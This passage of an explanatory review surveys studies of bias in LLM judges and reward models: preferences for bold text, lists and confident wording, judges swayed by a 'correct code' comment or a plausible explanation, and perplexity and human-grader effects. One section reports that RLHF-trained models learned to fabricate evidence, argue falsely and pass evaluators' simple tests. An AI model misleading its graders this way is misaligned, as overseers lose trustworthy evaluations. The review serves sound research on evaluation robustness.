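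The preferences vary a lot, except that everything in the table favored bold text. Skywork-Critic nearly always chose the answer with emojis, while FsfairX nearly always chose the one without. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. It had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists, so reducing some biases doesn't necessarily reduce the rest.

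Most of these results are tie-break preferences in the strict sense, because removing bold type or an exclamation mark doesn't change an answer's claims. Links are an exception because they offer the reader a source or further help. GPT-4 Turbo may have favored links for that reason, though it presumably couldn't check where they led.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at existing collections of verdicts, where the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in many ways at once. Humans seemed to like longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but usually less than GPT-4 did. Humans didn't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links.

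A small number of training examples that favour formatting can give a reward model a strong preference for it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 71,600 pairs of answers, after removing every example that contained bold text or lists. It chose the answer with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs that differed only in whether the answer had a list, and they labelled the one with the list as better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 500 pairs, the reward model chose the list 77.5% of the time. Adding the same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

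Zhang and colleagues then used reward models to train Llama-3-8B, a chatbot that already used a lot of bold text and lists. It used even more after training, including when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. Their explanation is that a chatbot can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

### Do wrong answers ever win?

Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text and other stylistic improvements led GPT-4 to prefer an answer with worse content. These are preference reversals, at least where the worse content was false, but the paper doesn't report how often they occur.

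Wu and Aji's experiment is older but more informative on this question. Their Elo ratings show how far each flaw lowered an answer's score below that of a correct, well-written answer of about 100 words. The figures below are differences between the published ratings.

| Flaw | GPT-4 | Claude-1.3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 67 | 55 | 25 |
| Spelling mistakes | 269 | 194 | 24 |
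| Half the length | 386 | 268 | 133 |
| About three major factual errors | 621 | 341 | 270 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 711 | 416 | 54 |

GPT-4 penalized spelling mistakes about four times as heavily as a minor factual error, while the experts considered both equally trivial. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

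These results suggest preference reversals, but there are two reservations besides the age of the judges. GPT-4 wrote the ungrammatical answers separately, while playing an English learner, so they may differ from the correct answers in content as well as grammar. The experts' ratings are also a rough standard, because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4 barely more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

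### Programs that do the same thing

A program is easier to classify as right or wrong than advice about stress, and changing its comments can't affect what it does. In *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests. They chose 200 problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong solution per problem, and removed all the comments. They altered every program in six ways that didn't change its behaviour, and asked judges whether it was correct. The judges had to explain their reasoning before answering and had no reference solution.

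The table gives the net change, in percentage points, in the share of programs that each judge called correct. The first figure in each cell is for correct programs and the second is for wrong ones. Each figure is an average over the five languages, calculated from the paper's results.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment reading "correct code" | +6.3 / +11.0 | +8.4 / +9.9 | +16.2 / +16.8 |
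| Comment saying an expert wrote it | +1.3 / +2.1 | +1.2 / +0.3 | −1.8 / −0.2 |
| Comment saying a beginner wrote it | −5.2 / −6.3 | −3.0 / −4.0 | −12.4 / −6.2 |
| Comments misdescribing the program | −24.5 / −17.2 | −15.5 / −9.4 | −17.5 / −5.8 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | −0.3 / +4.5 | +3.8 / +7.2 | +5.3 / +10.0 |
| An extra function that is never used | −4.3 / −1.0 | +3.6 / +2.4 | −0.1 / +2.1 |

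The comment "correct code" made all three judges more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, became more accurate on correct programs and less accurate on incorrect ones by almost the same amount, so its overall accuracy hardly changed, and reporting only that figure would have hidden the effect. The comment must have changed about one in six of its verdicts, and possibly more, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in these figures.

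The judges saw one program at a time, and in these cases an irrelevant comment turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. This is the pointwise equivalent of a preference reversal, which is defined for pairs. In one example, the judge reasoned soundly about a faulty program but declared it correct anyway after the comment was added.

The judges weren't very good at the task to begin with, which probably made them easier to sway. Before any alterations, GPT-4o approved 37% to 44% of the wrong programs, depending on the language.

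Only some of these changes test fluency bias. A false description of what a program does, which had the largest effect on GPT-4o and Gemini, is misinformation. A comment about a beginner concerns the author's identity. "Correct code" is the closest to confident wording, though it is an unpolished assertion.

Random variable names usually made judges more favourable, even though they make a program harder for people to read. Length may be part of the explanation. In Python, Gemini 2.0 Flash was less favourable to programs with one-letter names but more favourable to those with random names of two or more letters, and the effect grew with the length of the names. Adding many unused functions had a similar effect. With eight of them, Gemini approved 53% of the wrong programs, up from 37%. Moon and colleagues caution that their experiment can't fully separate the appearance of complexity from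 length.

Gemini was also told to write test cases and work through them before giving its verdict on the Python programs. The six changes then shifted its accuracy on wrong programs by 4.1 points on average instead of 8.4, but its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Gemini only reasoned about what the code would do. Running the tests would have given it results that don't depend on the comments in the code.

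## Can confident wording beat a correct answer?

An answer can sound confident by stating a claim flatly or by adding a phrase such as "I am certain". Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested both, along with expressions of doubt. In one half of their benchmark, EMBER, the judge is given a factual question, a reference answer and one answer from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and decides whether that answer is correct. Human graders had already marked these 2,000 answers right or wrong. In the other half, which covers just over 800 instructions, the judge chooses between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one without a reference answer. GPT-4o inserted the phrases, drawn from the 20 expressions of doubt and 20 of certainty that language models use most often.

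The table gives results in percent for the 844 correct answers from GPT-4 and for all pairs. "Flat" answers have no added phrase, and "emphatic" answers have an added phrase expressing certainty.

| Judge | Correct answer accepted, flat | Correct answer accepted, hedged | Correct answer chosen, both flat | Correct answer chosen, hedged against flat | Correct answer chosen, hedged against emphatic |
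|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.3 |

Hedging made GPT-4o reject far more correct answers, even though it had the reference answer to compare them with. It also rejected more of the wrong answers, 88.6% with hedging and 82.1% without. Hedging affected GPT-4o much less when it chose between two answers, but its error rate still rose from 6.7% to 11.7% when only the correct answer was hedged. These extra errors are preference reversals, and Llama-3-8B made so many of them that it chose the wrong answer more often than the correct one.

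The first two figures for GPT-4 Turbo come from the paper's separate results for its two sets of questions. The main table appears to swap this judge's results for correct and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues conclude from that table that GPT-4 Turbo, unlike the other judges, favoured answers with added phrases. With the columns swapped back, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 3.2 points fewer of GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged, in line with the other judges.

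Wrong answers in this experiment gained their advantage from expressing no doubt, and adding phrases of certainty didn't help them. Every judge in the table chose the hedged correct answer more often when the wrong one was emphatic than when it was flat. This may be because some of the phrases, such as "Confidence level: high", are odd to find in an answer.

Some of the hedges are very strong. About a quarter of all the hedges are "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know", "seems unlikely" or "not be entirely accurate", going by the frequencies Lee and colleagues list. "Seems unlikely" nearly denies the claim it accompanies, so a judge that rejects the answer may be responding to its meaning. The published averages mix these phrases with milder ones such as "it could be".

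Even the strong hedges don't seem to affect people's grading when they have a reference answer. Nine annotators, three for each version, graded 100 of the answers. They graded correctly 87.3% of the time for flat and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The test is small, but a drop like GPT-4o's would have shown up.

The penalty for hedging is larger when neither answer has a clear advantage. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, where both, one or neither could be correct. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but 22.8% of the time once they contained hedges. The hedges lowered the log-odds of it preferring GPT-4o's answer by about 1.6, compared with about 1.1 for the correct answer in the pairs where only one was correct.

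### Two reversals in 1,280

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (July 2026), Datta and Baitalik expected to find the same penalty in other languages. They wrote 320 short factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and put them into English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each answer had a flat version and one hedged with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably", for a total of 5,120 items. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and it always had a reference answer.

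In a pilot with five questions in four languages, GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of the correct flat answers and 60% of the correct hedged ones. Each group had only 20 answers, so the difference came from seven answers. When Datta and Baitalik looked at the errors, they found Hindi sentences that were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread. They simplified the templates, added automatic checks and ran the full benchmark. The judge then accepted 99.84% of the correct flat answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

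They attribute the change to the better templates, which is plausible, but the final benchmark also has 64 times as many questions, and many of the new ones may be easier. None of the ten remaining errors was related to hedging. Seven came from a question in which the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

The judge also compared answers in pairs, with instructions to choose the more correct one or call a tie.

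| Pair | Flat answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct answer, flat wrong answer | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

GPT-4o-mini almost always used hedging to choose between two correct answers, but it almost never picked a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. In the two cases where it seemed to, the answer counted as wrong may also have been correct, as an unhedged "Luna" would be against a hedged "Moon". Datta and Baitalik don't report which questions produced these two cases.

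When both answers were wrong, the judge called a tie 89% of the time (second row of the table). This doesn't fit well with Datta and Baitalik's description of the judge's behavior as a tie-break preference for assertive answers, because a judge that simply preferred flat answers should have preferred them here too. A better explanation may be that the judge compared each answer with the reference. A flat correct answer looks more like a short reference answer than a hedged correct one does, while neither wrong answer matches it. Datta and Baitalik raise a similar possibility, that flat answers fit the format expected for short factual questions, and they don't claim that their result shows a general bias against hedging.

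### How should a judge rank a hedge?

Preferring the flat version of a correct answer isn't obviously a mistake. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out the ranking they would expect from an unbiased reward model that is capable of the task. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for an expression of uncertainty, the scores should satisfy

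$$r(C) \geq r(C+U) \geq r(I+U) \geq r(I)$$

An unhedged correct answer is best, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer, which misleads the reader most. A standard way of scoring forecasts, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, gives the same order. If a hedged answer means 70% and an unhedged one means 100%, the penalties from best to worst are 0, 0.09, 0.49 and 1. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was right to prefer unhedged answers when both were correct. It was wrong to prefer them when both were incorrect, choosing the unhedged answer 116 times and the hedged one 30 times.

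Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. The models had no reference answers, as is normal for reward models. The table averages the published results over the four sets. Its middle columns show how often the correct answer scored higher than an unhedged wrong one. The figures for unhedged correct answers are calculated by adding the average hedging penalty back to the results for hedged ones.

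| Reward model | Flat correct answer wins | Hedged correct answer wins | Hedged wrong answer beats flat wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 50 | 40 | 34 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 59 | 28 | 5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 76 | 53 | 13 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 52 | 26 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 73 | 46 | 5 |

The average drop is 22.6 percentage points. The last model in the table led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time, but it still fell below chance when the correct answer was hedged. On the mathematics questions, it scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time. It had seemed fairly robust to confident wording in JudgeBiasBench, which used different cues and ordinary requests instead of exam-style questions. A model can therefore pass one test of confident wording and fail another.

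Almost all the models also put the two kinds of wrong answer in the wrong order, scoring confident ones above hedged ones. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. A chatbot trained on scores like those from the other models would learn to leave out uncertainty even when it was justified.

In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest score. A good reward model should favour "high" mainly on questions where it can identify the correct answer. The correlation between favouring "high" and identifying the correct answer was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa, so the models' preference for confident wording had little to do with their accuracy. However, removing a direction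 linked to hedging from the models' internal representations eliminated most of the penalty.

### Why do the results differ so much?

Having a reference answer can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o had one in EMBER, and its acceptance rate for correct answers still fell 19 points when they were hedged, while GPT-4o-mini had one in Datta and Baitalik's benchmark and showed no change. The hedges in EMBER were often much stronger, which could explain a good part of the gap. EMBER's answers were also harder to grade. In one example, the chatbot dates the association of jelly beans with Easter to the early 20th century, the reference answer gives the 1930s, and the human graders accepted the chatbot's answer. A judge unsure about such an answer might reject it because of a hedge. On the answers from Bing, GPT-4o's drop was only 6.6 points, so the effect depends on the answers as well as the judge.

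Question difficulty probably explains much of the difference in how often preferences reversed. Hedging lowered the correct answer's log-odds by about 1.2 with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, close to the 1.1 for Llama-3-70B in EMBER and about twice the 0.6 for GPT-4o. Skywork's accuracy fell by 27 points because it wasn't very good at the questions to begin with. If it had started at GPT-4o's 93%, the same penalty would have lowered its accuracy by about 12 points. (These are rough calculations that pool easy and hard questions.) Datta and Baitalik's questions were very easy for GPT-4o-mini, which could tell right from wrong almost perfectly when given the reference answer, so even a strong bias against hedging would rarely have reversed its preference.

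The type of judge could matter too. Researchers can prompt an LLM judge to consider only correctness, as EMBER and *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* did, whereas a reward model gives a single general score. The similar log-odds for Skywork and Llama-3-70B suggest that this difference may matter less than it seems to, but the two models were tested on different questions and hedges.

None of these three studies varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The simplest missing experiment would give one judge the same pairs with and without the reference answer. Another would vary the strength of the hedge from "probably" to "I don't know", and a third would give reward models and LLM judges identical pairs. None of the studies included an LLM judge from 2026. Assertive wrong answers rarely misled Claude Opus 4.6 in Yin and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment didn't add doubt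 to the correct answers the way EMBER did.

All three studies also inserted hedges into both correct and incorrect answers, so hedging did not indicate whether an answer was correct. In ordinary use, hedges are weak evidence of an error, which gives a judge that can't check an answer some reason to mark them down. That reason no longer applies when the judge has a reference answer, so GPT-4o's 19-point drop is more troubling than a similar drop in a reward model.

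### When a wrong answer comes with an explanation

A supporting argument can also make a wrong answer seem more credible. In October 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using judges that take images as well as text. Each judge saw a picture, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers in the main set, 84 correct and 96 incorrect, and supported them with explanations of 80 to 100 words.

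On average, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 29.7% when they came with a plain explanation. The table gives the percentage of answers that each of several judges rejected.

| Judge | Wrong answers, no explanation | Wrong answers, plain explanation | Correct answers, no explanation | Correct answers, plain explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
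| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6 | 30.2 | 33.3 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4 | 29.7 | 23.3 | 12.6 |

Most judges became more willing to accept correct answers as well. To separate this leniency from a loss of judgment, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures how well someone tells two things apart and how readily they say yes:

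$$d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})\right]$$

CRR is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, IRR is the share of correct answers it rejects, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily. Plain explanations lowered $c$ by 0.39 on average, but $d'$ did not clearly change.

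Accuracy alone can hide a judge's leniency toward answers that come with explanations. With a plain explanation, Gemma 3-27B accepted 69 of the 84 correct answers instead of 56, but rejected only 29 of the 96 wrong ones instead of 39. Its accuracy rose from 52.8% to 54.4% even though it caught fewer errors. In a benchmark where judges grade a chatbot's answers together with its explanations, this leniency would raise the chatbot's score even if its answers were no better.

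These results don't quite measure fluency bias, because an explanation makes claims of its own, and a judge that finds an image hard to read might reasonably treat those claims as evidence. Cai and colleagues' controls suggest that an explanation's content matters more than its style. An explanation that sounded thoughtful but contained nothing specific made judges slightly stricter. Cai and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite explanations with 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to authority. The rewritten explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points on average, about as much as a plain explanation did. Three models, including GPT-5.4 mini itself, rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and the ratings did not correlate with how well the technique worked. Persuasive language seems to add little when a wrong answer already has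 a plausible argument behind it.

The judges weren't good at the main set even without explanations, and Cai and colleagues ran them at the lowest reasoning setting. But a weaker version of the effect appeared on 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own. Persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, yet its rejection rate for wrong answers still fell by 6.2 percentage points, so knowing the right answer did not fully protect it.

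Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the judge's prompt on ten of the judges. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, raising the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% relative to the persuasive explanations alone. Telling it to work out its own answer first raised the rate by 13%. If the average for all 14 judges rose by the same proportions, it would reach about 37% and 33%, still below the 42.4% without explanations. The conservative instruction's effect varied widely between judges. It raised rejection by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B, to above its level without explanations, but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

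Attempts to correct the bias against hedged answers were just as inconsistent in EMBER. When Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B reason step by step before its verdict, it chose hedged correct answers over unhedged wrong ones 87.1% of the time, up from 72.0%. They report that reasoning made the judge more robust, but it had the opposite effect when the judge was given a reference answer: Llama-3-70B accepted only 80.0% of GPT-4's hedged correct answers after reasoning, compared with 91.8% when it answered directly. Warning the judge that hedging phrases might be deceptive changed results by less than three points in both settings, improving them for pairs and worsening them with a reference answer.

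## Why do judges reward fluent text?

The same correction can help one judge and harm another, so fluency bias may not have a single cause. Researchers have proposed four explanations. A judge may overrate text that a language model finds probable. It may have learned the bias from people, whose verdicts supply much of its training data. It may rely on polish because polished answers are better on average. Or comparing two answers may draw its attention to the most visible difference between them. All four explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, some of which fail.

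### Text that a model finds likely

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the text's likelihood. Long texts have tiny likelihoods, so researchers often use perplexity, which adjusts for length:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given the earlier ones. If the four tokens of a short sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its likelihood is 1/64 and its perplexity is about 2.8, the same as if the model were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Conventional, grammatical prose has low perplexity, while misspellings and odd word order raise it. A false claim in ordinary words can therefore have lower perplexity than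 a true claim that is clumsily worded.

In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B overrate text that has a high likelihood. The judges scored sentences written from structured data and corrections of ungrammatical sentences, all of which people had already scored. For each text, the researchers subtracted the human score from the judge's score and correlated the difference with the log of the text's likelihood. A judge that didn't overrate likely text would have a correlation of 0. GPT-3.5 had correlations of 0.38 for the sentences written from data and 0.43 for the corrections, and Llama-2-13B had 0.17 and 0.21.

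The bias also affected criteria that have little to do with good writing. GPT-3.5's correlation was 0.26 for fluency but 0.40 for data coverage, which is whether a sentence includes all the facts it should. Fluency bias could explain this, but a judge that gave less credit for completeness than people did would produce a similar correlation. This is because the measure doesn't adjust likelihood for length, and a sentence that covers more facts is usually longer and so less likely.

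Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, used perplexity instead. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 rate news article summaries that experts had also rated. The table gives the average perplexity of the summaries that received each rating. Coherence means how well the sentences fit together, and consistency means whether the summary agrees with the article.

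| Rating | Coherence, GPT-4 | Coherence, experts | Consistency, GPT-4 | Consistency, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.61 | 7.42 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.46 | 7.07 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.83 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.06 | 6.43 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts gave higher ratings to summaries with lower perplexity, but the trend was much steeper for GPT-4, especially for coherence. Some of the difference may come from how each used the scale. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, while GPT-4 was stricter, so its 5s may be a more select group. The source articles are better evidence, because GPT-4 wasn't asked to grade them. Summaries it rated 2 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those it rated 5. The experts' ratings showed no such trend.

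Perplexity could also explain self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers, because a model assigns high probability to text it wrote. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) measured self-preference on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested.

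That figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these pairs and the other answer in 278. Suppose that GPT-4's answer was really better in 95% of pairs and that people chose the worse answer by mistake 10% of the time. They would then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of pairs, close to the real 88%. A perfect judge would agree with them on 99% of those pairs but on only 32% of the rest, most of which would be human mistakes. It would get a self-preference score of 0.67 without any bias at all. (The 95% and 10% are invented.)

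The evidence on perplexity doesn't depend on that score. Wataoka and colleagues calculated perplexities for six older open models, most of which favoured the answer with the lower perplexity. Four of them did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, whether the answer was their own made little difference once perplexity was taken into account. Later tests found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured lower-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. But OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to test GPT-4, so the explanation remains untested for the judge with the strongest self-preference.

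These three studies found only correlations, since none of them changed a text's likelihood while keeping its quality the same. The experiment with programs came closer to doing so, and it showed the opposite pattern. Random variable names are extremely improbable text, but they usually made judges more favourable.

### The trouble with other languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, July 2026) found that judges tended to give higher scores to answers in languages with less training data. If familiar text earned higher scores, English should do best, because models train on more English than any other language. Four LLM judges and four reward models scored the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The LLM judges' average scores differed by up to half a point on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew at the top and languages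 such as Italian and French near the bottom. The reward models gave English the lowest average of all. Across languages, a reward model's score had a correlation of −0.81 with the language's share of web pages.

Scores also rose with the models' uncertainty. Zhou, Resck and colleagues added up the negative log-likelihood of every token in an answer, and this total correlated with the average reward score of each language at +0.81. They found the same pattern without using token probabilities. Qwen-2.5-72B gave higher scores in the languages where its verdict changed more when it judged the same answer five times.

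This finding contradicts a general rule that likely text scores higher, but it conflicts less with the older results than it seems. Models split unfamiliar languages into more tokens, and total negative log-likelihood rises with the number of tokens. Perplexity averages over tokens, and by that measure the 23 languages hardly differed. A preference for answers with more tokens might also explain part of the pattern. Within a single language, less likely answers to chat questions mostly received lower scores, which is consistent with the older results. For other kinds of questions, the direction varied between reward models.

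Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave pairwise judges, including GPT-5.1, an English answer and an answer in another language. Most judges favoured the English one, despite instructions to ignore language. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for many languages, the difference in perplexity between the answers correlated with its preference at only −0.3 to −0.4, accounting for 9% to 16% of the variation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that noise in measuring perplexity may have weakened the correlation. Even so, language predicted the verdicts beyond what perplexity could explain, most strongly for Yoruba.

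The two studies' results for English conflict, and nobody has explained why. One had judges score each answer alone, and the other had them compare answers. That difference can't be the whole reason, because *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several earlier studies in which judges scoring one answer at a time gave lower scores to answers in languages with less training data. Both 2026 studies found that language affects judgments even after controlling for likelihood. Likelihood is probably one cause of fluency bias within a language, but it predicts scores poorly in general.

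### Learning from human graders

People may be the original source of the bias. Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. People tend to like and believe a statement more when it is easy to read or when they have met it before. Stureborg and colleagues connect their result to the psychologist Robert Zajonc's 1968 work on liking things because they are familiar. The analogy is loose, because a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, and low perplexity is only the nearest equivalent of ease. Processing fluency matters more directly for the people who grade answers, whose choices are used to train both reward models and the chatbots that later serve as judges.

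In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects how well people spot errors. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowd workers then checked each answer for factual errors and other faults. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate, and excluded refusals to answer. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error.

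| Instruction to the model | Errors reported by crowd workers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet the crowd workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The researchers graded only a small sample, apparently 48 cautious answers and 57 assertive ones, and they weren't neutral because they had designed the experiment. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for error. But a reversal this large is hard to explain by chance alone.

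The crowd workers had little time to check answers. Their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google, but at the rates Hosking and colleagues paid, a typical worker would have spent about three minutes checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of fault. Workers seem to have relied on general impressions for what they couldn't check. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different question, workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although its facts hadn't changed.

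A separate group rated the answers for overall quality from 1 to 5, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score assertive answers higher and give accuracy too little weight.

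Training on another model's answers can transfer style without the knowledge behind it. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 questions, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the models scored no higher than they had before this training, and sometimes lower.

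In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both explain the difference between two methods of reinforcement learning. Both explanations start with an overview, continue with a list and end with a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the imitator's is entirely wrong. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Style doesn't account for all of the high ratings. The imitators also improved on the original models by usually following instructions, which the original models often failed to do.

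In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained to win human approval. A version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A programming model wrote solutions to contest problems. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, with a bonus for correct judgments. The table compares the models before and after RLHF.

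| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. After one kind of training, evaluators choosing between two options were right less than half the time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The result may therefore not apply to graders with enough time.

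Wen and colleagues show that training can raise approval without raising accuracy, and fluent wording is only one way this can happen. The question-answering model learned to invent evidence and to make consistent but false arguments, which are faults of content. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

### From a slight preference to a strong one

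If judges learned their preferences from people, it may seem odd that they hold them more strongly. Soumik's two annotators chose Markdown only 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always did. But a judge that had learned the human preference exactly could still behave this way. Reward models commonly train on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the difference between their scores:

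$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If people choose Markdown 57% of the time when the content is equal, a reward model that fits this preference correctly will score Markdown higher by $\ln(0.57/0.43) \approx 0.28$. It will do so in every tie, not in 57% of them. An LLM judge that named the answer most people would choose would also pick Markdown every time. A slight preference among people can therefore become a constant one in a judge, at least between equally good answers. A lead of 0.28 would overturn few verdicts about answers that clearly differ in quality, so this amplification explains preferences in ties better than it explains why judges sometimes choose the worse answer.

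Two experiments with training data show that labels can create a surface bias. In the study of lists and emojis, a few hundred labelled pairs were enough to create one. The other experiment found a bias towards short texts in machine translation. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) lengthened correct translations by adding further correct sentences from the same documents. The score from MetricX-24, a model trained on human error ratings, fell by 4 to 8 points out of 100, depending on the language.

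The bias against long translations seems to arise because human graders count errors, and long translations usually contain some. MetricX-24's training data included few long translations without errors, so it learned to associate length with mistakes. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained it on errors relative to length instead, most of the bias disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they only prompted, also gave longer translations lower scores, but they didn't trace the cause in its training. Human labels thus seem able to bias a judge towards longer or shorter answers, depending on what the graders rewarded.

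### Polish as evidence of quality

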